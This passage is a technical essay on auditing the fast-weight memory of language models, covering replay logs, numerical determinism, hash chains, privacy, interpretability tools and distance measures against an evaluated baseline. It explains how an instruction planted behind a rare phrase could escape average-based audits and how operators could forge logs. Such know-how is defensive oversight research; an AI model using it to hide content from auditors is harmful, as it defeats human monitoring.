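| Item | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the checkpoint, taken with every response | The software can switch files during a run |
| Initial state | It may be a saved state instead of the one in the checkpoint |
| Every token the model read or generated, in order | The model's own output also causes writes |
| Chunk boundaries, and tokens still waiting to be written | Writes in the same chunk are computed without each other |
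| Precision of the state, rounding method and random seeds | Rounding can erase small writes |
| Accumulators and momentum buffers | Past changes influence the next one |
| Position and write counters | They can affect how the memory is addressed |
| Attention cache and recent inputs to convolutions | They affect the next keys and values |
| Chip type, software versions, division of the model between chips, batch size at each step | They affect rounding |
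| Resets, restored states and forks | They break or branch the history |

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Recording one hash at the start of a run is not enough, because the wewights can change during the run. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) report in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* that Ollama, the program serving their models, automatically converted two of them to new weight files partway through a test, so the first responses came from the old files and the rest from the new ones. They now plan to record the hash with each response. They also could not reproduce their published figure of 57% for well-supported explanations, partly because they had not kept the individual outputs.

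The log must include the model's actual answers because an auditor may not get the same ones again. Models usually choose each token partly at random. Even with the randomness fixed, a small numerical error can change one token and then everything after it, as *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes. During replay, the auditor should feed in the recorded tokens instead of the ones the model generates.

The operator sets the state's precision separately from the checkpoint's, and this choice can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Lost in Rounding*, Weng, Chen and Liu (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 590 competition mathematics problems. Storing the state in bf16 instead of 32 bits, with no other change, lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 70.8%, mostly because more answers hit the length limit. In bf16, a change smaller than about 1/500 of the stored number can be lost to rounding. An auditor who replayed a bf16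 model's log at 32 bits would restore writes that the running model had lost.

Stochastic rounding fixed the problem in Weng and colleagues' tests of the same model, raising accuracy to 87.6%. It rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely, so small changes are preserved on average. But replaying a run then also requires the random seeds. *Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 already stores its states using stochastic rounding.

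Published state sizes can leave out part of what a replay needs. Cai and colleagues count the fast weights but not the accumulators or momentum. If each of those takes as much space as the fast weights, a snapshot is three times the published size. Because their models write only at the end of a chunk, a snapshot just before a boundary contains nothing from the last few thousand tokens, and the record must include those tokens separately. A replay may also need counters, like the one in Yu and colleagues' robot memory, which take almost no space but are easy to forget. Replaying Qwen3.8-27B also requires the inputs from the previous three tokens, because its fast-weight layers blend neighbouring tokens before each write.

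### Why a replay can differ from the original

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. In bf16, the numbers just above 256 go up in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Graphics chips split long sums between many parallel units, and the split can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. The same text can therefore produce slightly different keys, values and gates on a busy server and in an auditor's laboratory.

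Cankaya found that these differences are mostly predictable. With the same type of chip, model file, software, division of the model between chips and number of requests in each batch, repeated runs gave identical results, whatever the other requests contained. The exceptions were some routines for models with compressed integer weights, which add up partial results in whatever order they arrive. Changing the software from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 shifted internal values by 1 to 5%. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. It reproduced all 71 million values compared in an attention block, so an auditor may not need the operator's hardware. But these tests covered transformers, and the results may not apply to models like Mamba, whose parallel scans add numbers in a different pattern.

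Operators can instead run software that always adds in the same order. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the modes of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, that are meant to do this. The test most relevant to replay compared text that a model had generated one token at a time with the same text read in one go. vLLM's mode matched in all 384 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Gemma 3 4B it matched in 5 or 192 of 384, depending on the attention code. The paper's own system, also called Vosti, passed all 5,488 of its comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models, none of which has fast-weight layers.

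Replaying the generated tokens one at a time would avoid the mismatch, but it is slow. *DeltaLog* (2026) reports about 8 milliseconds per token for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, so 13,000 tokens would take nearly two minutes. The number of chips sharing the model can also change the results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes routines that give identical results regardless of that number.

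Estimates of how much consistent ordering slows computation vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) says that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab lowered throughput by about 61.5%, while Cankaya puts the loss at about 20%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead of its own routines minimal. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact results slowed everything in its batch by 56%.

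An auditor who only wants to know what the memory contained can probably accept an approximate replay. *DeltaLog* changes the timing and order of additions in the fast-weight updates. After 128 tokens, its states differed from those of the standard calculation by less than one part in a million for Gated DeltaNet and about five parts in ten thousand for Kimi Delta Attention, a related rule. Small errors also tend to fade. In *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization*, a one-off disturbance of 1% shrank to a tenth of its size within about 2,900 tokens.

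Even a tiny error changes a hash completely, so an auditor can't use hashes to tell a near-perfect replay from a false one. *DiFR* (2025) offers checks that tolerate numerical noise. One compares a provider's output with that of a trusted copy using the same random seed, and it detected a switch to 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Another compresses a model's internal activations into short fingerprints that an auditor can compare approximately. Operators could store similar fingerprints for fast weights, but they would first have to measure whether a missing paragraph changes the fingerprint more than rounding does.

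### Making the log tamper-evident

An operator under investigation has a motive to edit the log. A hash chain makes edits visible by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, r_i)

Here r_i is the *i*-th record, and H is a cryptographic hash function, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Suppose the operator adds a record every night and on Friday wants to remove an embarrassing exchange from Tuesday's record. The edit changes Tuesday's hash, which changes Wednesday's and then Thursday's. The operator could recalculate all three, since the method is public, but an auditor who received the original hash on Thursday night would see that the new one is different. The chain works only if the operator regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside the company.

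Serving software already uses chained hashes to find saved text in 16-token blocks. These hashes may be designed for speed rather than to resist forgery. In Vosti, a matching hash only identifies a candidate, and the system then compares the candidate's tokens directly. For auditing, the operator would need a separate cryptographic chain that covers the inputs, the checkpoint hash and the hash of each snapshot.

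A hash chain can't show that the log is complete. If the operator never logs a conversation, every hash still matches. Fast weights offer a partial check, because the missing conversation also changed them. The auditor can copy the live state, replay the log and check whether the result differs from the copy by more than numerical noise. The auditor has to make that copy, since a dishonest operator could replay the incomplete log and hand over the result as the live state. The auditor should also check often, before later writes hide the missing conversation's effect.

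A matching checkpoint hash shows that two files are the same, but not how the developer made them. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that nobody can confirm a claimed training procedure this way, because training runs don't repeat bit for bit. Similarly, a successful replay shows that the text and the internal values belong together, but the model may not have written the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and produce matching fingerprints.

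Token logs also leave out the decisions people made about the system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger that links technical events to approvals and exceptions, and provides open-source software for it. In one of its scenarios, a bank investigating bad mortgage advice needs to know which model version was live, which prompt templates it used and who approved them. With fast weights, the ledger would also need to record which state each customer's copy had, and who authorised any restored copy or consolidation.

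### Privacy and deletion

An input log contains everything users typed, word for word. A write log can be nearly as revealing, even though it looks like columns of numbers. If the model's first layer has fast weights, that layer's keys and values depend only on the last few tokens, so someone with the checkpoint could recover the text by trying possible tokens one after another. Snapshots are harder to read but can still hold personal information.

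An operator can delete a conversation from the log without breaking the hash chain if the chain is built from hashes of the records, because the operator can delete the text and keep its hash. Each record should also include a long random number that is deleted with the text. Otherwise, anyone with the hash could test guesses at a short message by hashing them. After the deletion, nobody can replay that part of the log, so the auditor has to start again from the next snapshot. That snapshot, every later one and the live memory may still hold traces of the deleted conversation. If the operator deletes the snapshots too, the auditor can't explain the current state. When users share a memory, one person's deletion request leaves a gap in the record for all of them.

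Some developers avoid the problem by collecting very little. Ghifiardi and Rachman's tool checks private code on the user's own machine, and they plan to improve it with user feedback that contains only rule names, verdicts and scores. That protects the code, but nobody could rebuild a fast-weight state from such a log. Operators may not be able to collect so little where a law requires logs.

Encrypting the log and controlling the keys separately can limit who reads it. Operators also need to match the log's lifetime to the memory's. If an operator deletes inputs after 90 days but keeps the fast weights for a year, text that nobody can trace may still influence the memory. The operator could instead reset the memory every 90 days and delete each period's inputs and snapshots only after the reset. This would keep every live state explainable, but users would lose whatever the assistant had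 learned about them.

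## Reading what has been written

An operator with good records can give an auditor a model's exact state on any past day. For the illustrative model with 288 heads, that state is 4.7 million unlabelled numbers. The auditor usually wants to know something like whether the model has stored a customer's medical history or an instruction to ignore safety warnings, and cannot tell this from any single number.

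### Why the numbers do not show the content

A query with a 1 in one position and 0 in all the others returns one row of the matrix, so 128 such queries return all of it. Working out what the model stored is harder, because different sets of memories can add up to the same matrix. In the table below, two copies of a model each store two key-value pairs with the Hebbian sum. Each value equals its key to keep the arithmetic short.

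| Copy | Keys | Rows added by the first write | Rows added by the second write | Rows of the final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) | (0.36, 0.48), (0.48, 0.64) | (0.64, −0.48), (−0.48, 0.36) | (1, 0), (0, 1) |

Each copy returns the right value for each of its own keys. An auditor who has only the final matrix can't tell which pairs went into it.

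The meaning of a state also depends on the queries used to read it, which the model computes from its slow weights and the text that comes next. In a plain linear layer, a developer could rotate every key and query in the same way. All the numbers in the matrix might change, but the model's answers would stay the same, because a read depends only on how the query lines up with the stored keys. A large number in row 40 therefore means little to someone who doesn't know what queries the slow weights produce. Ordinary queries also don't retrieve everything in the state. For example, everyday conversation may never retrieve an instruction that someone has planted under a key that only a rare phrase matches.

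A fast-weight matrix usually stores more associations than it has capacity for, so they share overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out that retrieval then gets worse gradually, whereas some other memory systems drop whole entries. An old item becomes harder to distinguish from newer ones, and an auditor cannot identify a clear moment when it is gone.

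The size of the state gives only a rough idea of how much is in it. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports that the number of associations a model can correctly retrieve grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state. But the models reached that level when trained directly on recall, and ordinary language-model training did not reliably produce the same ability. Testing a memory by asking the model about it is therefore risky. A model that fails to repeat a passage may just be bad at retrieval, and traces of the passage could still affect its other answers.

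States have some internal order. Researchers at ByteDance, in *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025), matched each token to the row of the state matrix where its key was largest, and found that tokens matched to the same row tended to have similar values. An ordinary layer blurs this order by writing a little of every token into every row. Their design writes each token to only a few rows, which makes the rows more distinct. They did this to improve recall, but it should also make a state easier to read.

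### BDH, a model with a readable memory

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) goes much further in this direction. It presents Pathway's language model BDH, which has a memory that people are supposed to be able to read one entry at a time.

BDH consists of a large number of artificial neurons. Its fast weights form a matrix σ with one entry for each pair of neurons, which Kosowski and colleagues call a synapse. When one neuron is active and a second becomes active directly afterwards, the synapse between them gets stronger by the product of the two activities. If the first has an activity of 0.5 and the second 0.4, the synapse gains 0.2. For all pairs at once, this is a Hebbian write:

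σ_t = (σ_{t−1} + y_t x_tᵀ) D

Here *y* lists the activities of the first set of neurons, *x* lists those of the second, and *D* makes content fade or rotate as it ages. The paper compares a synapse to a rule of inference, since a strong synapse makes the model more likely to go from the first idea to the second. The synapse stores this tendency but doesn't record a fact as true or false.

Several features of this design make single entries easier to interpret. Activities are never negative, so writes mostly build up rather than cancel out. Only about 5% of the entries in *y* are active at a time, so a token adds to about one row in twenty. BDH also applies a cutoff to each neuron separately, setting negative values to zero. Rotating the neurons would change which ones get cut off, so the rotation problem largely disappears and a particular synapse can keep the same meaning from one text to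 the next.

The large number of neurons also helps. The model in the main experiment had 49,152, compared with the 128 numbers in a typical key. Kosowski and colleagues prove that linear attention with *n* neurons can keep up to about *n* stored pairs apart under favourable conditions, and about √n under much weaker ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. The square root of 49,152 is about 222, so even in this model, stored pairs could interfere with each other on a long document if conditions were unfavourable.

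#### The currency synapse

That experiment used a small model, with eight layers and about 38 million parameters. Kosowski and colleagues trained it on European Parliament debates and their translations between English and Spanish, Portuguese or French. They took σ for one head in layer 5, discarded negative and very small entries, and searched the rest for synapses that could separate sentences containing a concept from sentences without it.

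One identified synapse responds to currencies and another to countries. The currency synapse strengthens abruptly after the name of a currency. It reacts to both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling", which suggests that it responds to the concept rather than a particular string of letters.

To check the result, they had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. If every sentence in the first group is compared with every sentence in the second, there are 2,500 pairs. The currency sentence had the higher synapse value in 2,368 of them, or 95%. This count is the Mann–Whitney U statistic, and a result so lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁴ tries. (Kosowski and colleagues also give a rank-biserial correlation of 0.86, but the usual formula, 2 × 2,368/2,500 − 1, gives 0.89.)

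The new sentences matter because σ has so many entries that some will separate almost any two small groups of sentences by luck, and a synapse found that way would probably fail on new ones. The test was still fairly easy, because parliamentary politics is further from currencies than bank loans or petrol prices are, and a synapse for money in general would also have passed. The test also measures only what makes the synapse stronger, not how much it affects the model's output. Other synapses may respond to currencies too, so a low value in this one doesn't mean that the model has read nothing about them.

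#### The compressed state

The version of BDH that runs efficiently on graphics chips never stores σ, which would have about 2.4 billion entries per layer for 49,152 neurons. It instead stores a compressed matrix, ρ, with 256 numbers per neuron, or 12.6 million per layer. Apart from some rescaling, ρ = Eσ, where *E* is a fixed matrix that compresses each column of σ from 49,152 numbers to 256. Many different σ matrices give the same ρ, so ρ alone is not enough to recover σ.

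Kosowski and colleagues therefore had to reconstruct σ from the activities at every earlier token, adding up the products y xᵀ after fading each by the right amount. An auditor would have to do the same, because a snapshot of a running BDH model contains ρ, which has no separate entry for the currency synapse. To recover the synapse, the auditor also needs an input log to replay or a record of past activities. This is much less work if the auditor already knows which synapse to follow, because its value depends on only a few activities per token.

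The activities could also show when the model stored something new. In a separate experiment, Kosowski and colleagues trained a four-layer BDH model on sequences in which a random eight-letter word appeared eight times in a row. Neurons in the higher layers were active when the word first appeared and went quiet during the repetitions. A repeated eight-letter word is a very simple case, but if the pattern holds for ordinary text, an auditor could start with the moments of high activity instead of reading the whole log.

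BDH matched GPT-2-type transformers in its developers' tests, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. But most auditors will work with models like Qwen3.5 or Mamba-2, whose developers did not design the memory to be read.

### WriteSAE, a dictionary for existing models

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) tries to read the memory of models already in use, with a method based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's internal values as a sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a dictionary. Researchers have mostly applied sparse autoencoders to the vectors that pass between a model's layers.

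Each write multiplies a key by a value, which gives a matrix of rank one. Young restricts the atoms to the same form, w cᵀ, where *w* corresponds to a key and *c* to a value. (I changed Young's letters to match the earlier formulas.) In a head of 128 by 128 numbers, describing such an atom takes 256 numbers, while an unrestricted atom takes 16,384 and may mix many writes together.

To build the dictionaries, Young ran 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each through Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with Gated DeltaNet layers, and collected the state of each head after every token. For each head, the autoencoder learned 2,048 atoms and could use at most 32 of them at a time to approximate a state:

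S ≈ M + Σ a_i w_i c_iᵀ

*M* is the average state, and a_i is the strength of atom *i*. Training reduced the squared error of this approximation. Young studied one of the 16 heads in layer 9 most closely, and only 316 of its 2,048 atoms were ever active on new text.

Some of the active atoms have a recognisable role. One responds to punctuation next to the numbers in a list, another to pieces of proper names that the text has just introduced, and a third to the continuation of factual passages. These categories are very broad for an audit. An auditor could learn from the proper-name atom that the text had introduced a name, but not whose name it was.

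#### The replacement test

An atom could fit the state well without reflecting how the model works, so Young tested whether atoms could replace the model's own writes. At each position where the dictionary was active, Young took the strongest atom and ran the model three times, replacing the real write with that atom in the first run, deleting the write in the second, and replacing it with a random atom of the same strength in the third. Young then compared the model's next-token predictions in each run with those of an unmodified run using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

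The atom gave a closer result than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, taken from one head in each of layers 1, 9 and 17. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with a random atom. The choice of head doesn't seem to explain the result, since the 15 testable heads in layer 9 averaged 89.3%, with a low of 82.6%.

Doing better than deletion is a low standard, however. The model's most likely next token still changed in about 40% of cases with the atom in place, compared with 63 to 70% after deletion. The size of the effects is also uncertain. In a separate test on 20 passages, Young deleted every write at which one large class of atoms was active, and the model's prediction error rose by only 0.005 bits per token. That is surprisingly little if deleting one write can shift the predictions as much as it appeared to in the replacement test.

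#### Predicting the effect of a write

Young also derived a formula for how a write affects later output. Suppose that somebody adds a small extra write, w cᵀ, to the state of a Gated DeltaNet head. The model goes on reading, and both the altered and the unaltered state receive the same later writes. If one state is subtracted from the other, those writes cancel, and only the extra content remains. Each later token changes this difference, δS, in the same way as it changes any old content:

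δS_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) δS_{t−1}

If the later keys are nearly at right angles to *w*, the bracket has almost no effect, and the difference just shrinks with the gates. Let *G* be the product of all the values of α since the write. A read with the query *q* then returns an extra G (w·q) c. To find out how this affects a particular word, Young multiplies it by the word's output vector *e*, which the model uses to calculate the word's score:

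change in score ≈ G × (w·q) × (c·e)

For example, if α is 0.999 for 1,000 tokens, *G* is 0.37. With w·q = 0.5 and c·e = 4, the word's score rises by 0.74, which roughly doubles its odds of being the next word.

This is close to what an auditor wants, because it connects a stored pattern to the words it makes more likely. Young reports a median R² of 0.98, where 1 means that the formula accounts for all the variation in the measurements. But later layers also change the signal before it reaches the output, and Young includes their effect in *G*. Young states in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but in the appendix estimates *G* from the measured effects themselves. The 0.98 is therefore stronger evidence for the form of the equation than for its ability to predict effects in advance.

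In a harder test, Young used the formula to choose what to write in order to make a given word more likely, then measured the result in 2,000 trials. The word's score moved in the predicted direction in 84.6% of trials, but the predictions of how far it would move were almost useless, with an R² of −0.06.

Strong writes can nevertheless control what the model produces. Besides erasing one atom's writes, Young inserted content at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength. Words that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared within the next 20 tokens in all 300 trials, compared with a third of the time without the insertion. Words that the model had ranked much lower never appeared.

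### Where WriteSAE fails

The replacement test gave very different results on other models. In the table, alignment is the median cosine between each atom in the group that best matches writes and the real write most similar to it. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Atom closer than deletion | Alignment with the model's writes |
|---|---|---|
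| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 92.4% of 4,851 positions | 0.262 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 48% of 600 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (Gated DeltaNet) | Not tested | 0.085 |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 88.1% of 2,500 | 0.058 |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 45.3% of 6,591 | 0.180 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | 48.3% of 395 | 0.997 |

Chance is 50%, so the test failed on half of the models in the table. The most worrying failure is on Qwen3.5-4B, which has the same type of memory as the model where the method worked and is still small by current standards. Young tested one head in one layer of it, and other heads might do better. Alignment also falls steadily as the Qwen models get bigger. Alignment is the only evidence for the 27-billion-parameter model, and it doesn't show whether the atoms would pass a replacement test.

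The autoencoder for Qwen3.5-4B reproduced the state more accurately than the one for the 0.8B model, so poor training did not cause the failure on Qwen3.5-4B. Training rewards an autoencoder for reproducing the whole state, which is the sum of a long series of writes. An autoencoder can reproduce that sum accurately without identifying the individual writes, and the two copies in the first table of this section show why. Young suggests training future dictionaries to match the writes directly.

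The two goals diverge even more clearly on DeltaNet. Its best atoms, of which there were only six, pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the model's writes, yet replacing writes with them worked no better than deleting the writes. Young's explanation is that without a gate, old content doesn't fade, so an atom trained on the state captures the average direction of everything written so far, which is a poor substitute for any one write. On Mamba-2, by contrast, atoms with almost no alignment to the writes replaced them well. Auditors who can't run the replacement test therefore can't rely on alignment instead.

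The dictionaries also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. When Young repeated the training from different starting points, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in the new dictionary, though the broad classes of atoms were similar in size each time. Two auditors could therefore study the same head and produce almost entirely different lists of what it can store. This also makes it hard to compare states across dictionaries.

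A simpler method did equally well in the setting where WriteSAE did best. Young trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the state, without restricting the shape of its atoms, and took the strongest rank-one part of its output. On one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, this beat deletion at 91.4% of positions, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. WriteSAE's restricted atoms did help on Mamba-2, where they scored 82.9% and the simpler method 76.3% in an earlier, smaller test.

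The formula for a write's effect transferred less well than the replacement test. Its R² was slightly below zero on both Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B. The method of inserting content that had worked on Qwen3.5-0.8B had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. The one success on Qwen3.5-4B came from strengthening atoms in layer 9 that respond to the ends of sentences, which cut line breaks in the model's output by a third. The same approach failed for proper names in layer 12 because that layer's dictionary had no atom that clearly picked them out.

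The whole project took about 180 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics chip, and training a single configuration took about 6 hours. If each head also took 6 hours, training dictionaries for all 288 heads of the illustrative model would take about 1,700 hours. The auditor would probably have to repeat the work for each new checkpoint, because the slow weights determine what the keys and values mean.

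### Linear probes

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a linear probe, which is much simpler than a dictionary. To detect medical information, for example, the auditor would collect states from a model that had read medical records and from one that had read other documents, and fit a weight to each number in the matrix. The probe's score for a new state is

score = b + Σ P_ij S_ij

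where *P* holds the fitted weights and *b* is a constant. For one head, *P* has 16,384 weights. With only 1,000 examples, so many weights can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so accuracy on the training examples means nothing. The auditor has to test the probe on new texts, preferably of a different kind. Otherwise, a probe for medical records might really be detecting the layout of a hospital form.

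Probes are closely related to the model's own reads. If *P* is a single product w cᵀ, the sum equals c·(Sᵀw), so the probe reads the memory with the query *w* and measures how far the result points in the direction *c*. A probe with unrestricted weights adds up many such measurements, some of which may use queries that the model never produces. It can therefore detect content that has no effect on the model's behaviour. The replacement test doesn't help here, because a probe doesn't have the shape of a write and can't replace one, as Young notes.

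When a probe finds nothing, the content may still be there in a form that the probe can't detect. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, prove that if a transformer reads a feature through a linear step, the feature must lie in the same directions in every context, so a linear probe can find it. To see what happens without that condition, they trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model got about 95% of the answers right, but a linear probe on the same internal values got only about 20%, so the probe missed most of the information the model was using.

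Saurez and colleagues studied only transformers, but part of their argument may carry over to fast-weight matrices, because a read from such a matrix is also linear when the query is fixed. The argument is less likely to hold for test-time training designs whose memory is a two-layer network, because reads from that memory are nonlinear. Linear probes will probably miss more in these models.

### Subspaces in Mamba

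Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that matter most to its memory, without trying to identify what each part stores. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, did this in a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2. For each token, Mamba computes a step size, Δ, which controls how strongly the token updates the state. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activity that varied strongly with these updates, which they call subspaces, and kept those whose removal made the model's predictions worse.

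They then multiplied the activity in these subspaces by 2 or 5 in a layer that seemed to be an information bottleneck. This improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, so the subspaces affect how well such models use their memory.

They are much less useful for finding specific content. The procedure kept 668 of 768 subspaces, or 87%, which hardly narrows the search. When Sunku Mohan and colleagues disturbed the subspaces and tested the model on nine kinds of fact, its perplexity rose on all of them, by 46% for the continents of countries and by 475% for capital cities. Disturbing so much of a model would probably hurt almost any ability. The model had also learned these facts in training, so they were in its slow weights, and the experiment gives little evidence about where Mamba keeps something that a user told it an hour ago.

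### What an auditor can claim

A positive reading shows only that a detector for a named concept, with a known error rate on new text, gave a high value on a particular state. The error rate matters a great deal when the content is rare. Suppose a detector for medical records catches 85% of the states that contain them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 users have such records in their state, the detector flags 85 of those users and 990 others, so only 8% of its alarms are correct.

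An input log lets the auditor check each alarm against what the user wrote. Searching the log is also an easier and more reliable way to find out what the model has read than any of these methods. The state is useful for working out how much of that text can still influence the model. An auditor with a write log can do this by calculating how far each write has faded and how much of it later corrections have cancelled.

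None of these methods can show that a state is free of unwanted content. The currency synapse covers one concept, and a probe finds only the property it was trained on. WriteSAE's dictionary appears to cover more, but it only approximates a state, and a planted instruction could be in the part it leaves out. After a clean result, the auditor can report which concepts the detectors cover and how often each detector misses known examples.

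## Comparing a state with the evaluated baseline

Detectors only help an auditor who knows what to look for. An auditor who doesn't can subtract the memory state that evaluators tested from the live one. The resulting matrix of changes, ΔS, reflects every write since the test, whether or not anyone has a detector for its content. Most of the changes will be harmless, because the memory is meant to change as the model runs. The auditor therefore needs a measure of ΔS that makes the important changes stand out.

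### States under the same checkpoint and different ones

Subtraction works when both states come from the same checkpoint, as when an auditor compares one user's states from April and June, or two users' states from the same day. The same slow weights produce the keys and queries for both states, so row 40 of a head's matrix has the same role in each.

If the developer releases a new checkpoint in May, comparing the April and June states entry by entry no longer means much. Nazari and Rusch (2026) prove in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* that the rotation problem described earlier also affects Gated DeltaNet layers. Suppose one checkpoint stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0), so its state is (1, 0). In another checkpoint, every key and query is rotated by 90 degrees, so it stores the same value under (0, 1) and its state is (0, 1). Each model returns 1 for its own query. The two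 models always give the same answers, even though the difference between their states is longer than either state.

Real layers have slightly less freedom than this. Most pass their keys and queries through small convolutions that blend each channel with its own recent values, and Nazari and Rusch point out that a rotation would mix different channels together. A developer could still reorder the channels along with their filters. Two separately trained checkpoints also learn different keys, so there is no reason to expect row 40 to have the same function in both.

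Closely related checkpoints are an exception. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* compares the states of Qwen3.8-27B with and without 4-bit rounding of its weights, which makes sense because rounding doesn't rearrange the state's layout. Light fine-tuning may also preserve the layout, since fine-tuned models' weights stay close to the original weights, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). To check, an auditor can run the same text through both checkpoints and measure how far apart the resulting states are. For unrelated checkpoints, the auditor has to replay the user's input log on the new one and compare the models' answers.

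### Raw distance

The simplest measure is the raw distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes:

‖ΔS‖ = √(Σ ΔS_ij²)

Calculating the raw distance between a state and the baseline requires only two snapshots. Dividing that distance by the size of the baseline state gives a percentage, and two unrelated states of equal size will be about 141% apart (√2, if they are at right angles). The 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B had states that differed from the original's by a steady 12.6%, but its average score on five benchmarks fell only from 85.6 to 85.1. A model's state can therefore be a sizeable raw distance from the baseline while its abilities remain almost unchanged.

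A few rows and columns can also dominate the total. In *STEPQuant*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the largest row in this model's states was about 10 times the size of the median row, and the largest column about 19 times the size of the median column. Because the formula squares each change, a 5% change in one row adds 100 times as much to the total as a 5% change in a row one-tenth its size.

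### Read-weighted distance

A change matters only if the model reads it. When the state changes by ΔS, a read with the query *q* changes by ΔSᵀq. The read-weighted distance is the average squared length of that change:

D_read = E‖ΔSᵀq‖² = tr(ΔSᵀ Σ_q ΔS), with Σ_q = E[q qᵀ]

Here E is the average over the queries the model issues, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ_q is the second-moment matrix of the queries, which reflects how often and how strongly they point in each direction. An auditor can estimate it by running the model on typical text and averaging q qᵀ.

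The changes (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) move a two-number state the same raw distance. The first changes the result of a read with the query (1, 0) by 0.1, and the second leaves it unchanged. If the model used only that query, the read-weighted distances would be 0.01 and 0. In the table below, one query in 10,000 is (0, 1) and the rest are (1, 0). The table also includes a third, larger change made by an attacker.

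| Change to the state | Raw distance | Read-weighted distance | Effect on a read with (1, 0) | Effect on a read with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1), planted | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |

The planted change is ten times as large as the first one but has a hundredth of its read-weighted distance. When the rare query comes, the planted change alters the read by 1. An attacker who plants an instruction behind an unusual phrase relies on the phrase being too rare to raise the average much, so an auditor who looks only at the average will miss the instruction.

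One remedy is to calculate the largest singular value of ΔS, which is the largest effect it could have on any query of length one. A single planted write puts all its strength into one direction, so it stands out on this measure. A change of the same raw size spread evenly over 128 directions would have a largest singular value only 9% as big. But Nazari and Rusch confirm that ordinary states also concentrate most of their strength in a few directions, so harmless changes may look similar to a planted write. The measure also includes queries the model never issues.

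Some evidence suggests that the weighting works for everyday queries. Yao and colleagues scored each row of the state by how strongly typical queries read it, sorted the rows into eight groups by score, and stored one group at a time in 4 bits. In both models they tested, perplexity generally rose more when the group had higher scores. Rounding to 4 bits produces larger errors in some groups than in others, so error size may explain part of the result.

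*Low-Bit Recurrent States in Hybrid Language Models* extends the idea from the next read to all later ones. After ℓ more tokens, decay and corrections have turned the difference ΔS into Φ_ℓ ΔS, where Φ_ℓ is the product of the matrices α(I − βkkᵀ) for those tokens. Adding up the effects on all later reads means replacing Σ_q with

W = Σ_ℓ E[Φ_ℓᵀ q_ℓ q_ℓᵀ Φ_ℓ]

which control engineers call an observability Gramian. If α is constant and nothing overwrites the difference, W is Σ_q times α²/(1 − α²). That factor is 4.3 when α is 0.9 and 499 when α is 0.999, so the same difference matters over a hundred times more in a head that forgets slowly. The paper uses such weights to decide which rows deserve more storage. When its authors shuffled the decay weights between rows, predictions got worse in all 32 test passages.

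Weighted distances from different layers can't simply be added up, however. Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, stored one layer's state at a time in 4 bits and measured the damage to Qwen3.5-4B's predictions. The first fast-weight layer accounted for 80% of the total damage, although it was one of the fastest to forget. The test used only eight passages, but the imbalance is large. Every later layer builds on the first one's output, and a distance calculated inside a single layer doesn't include that effect.

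### Output distance

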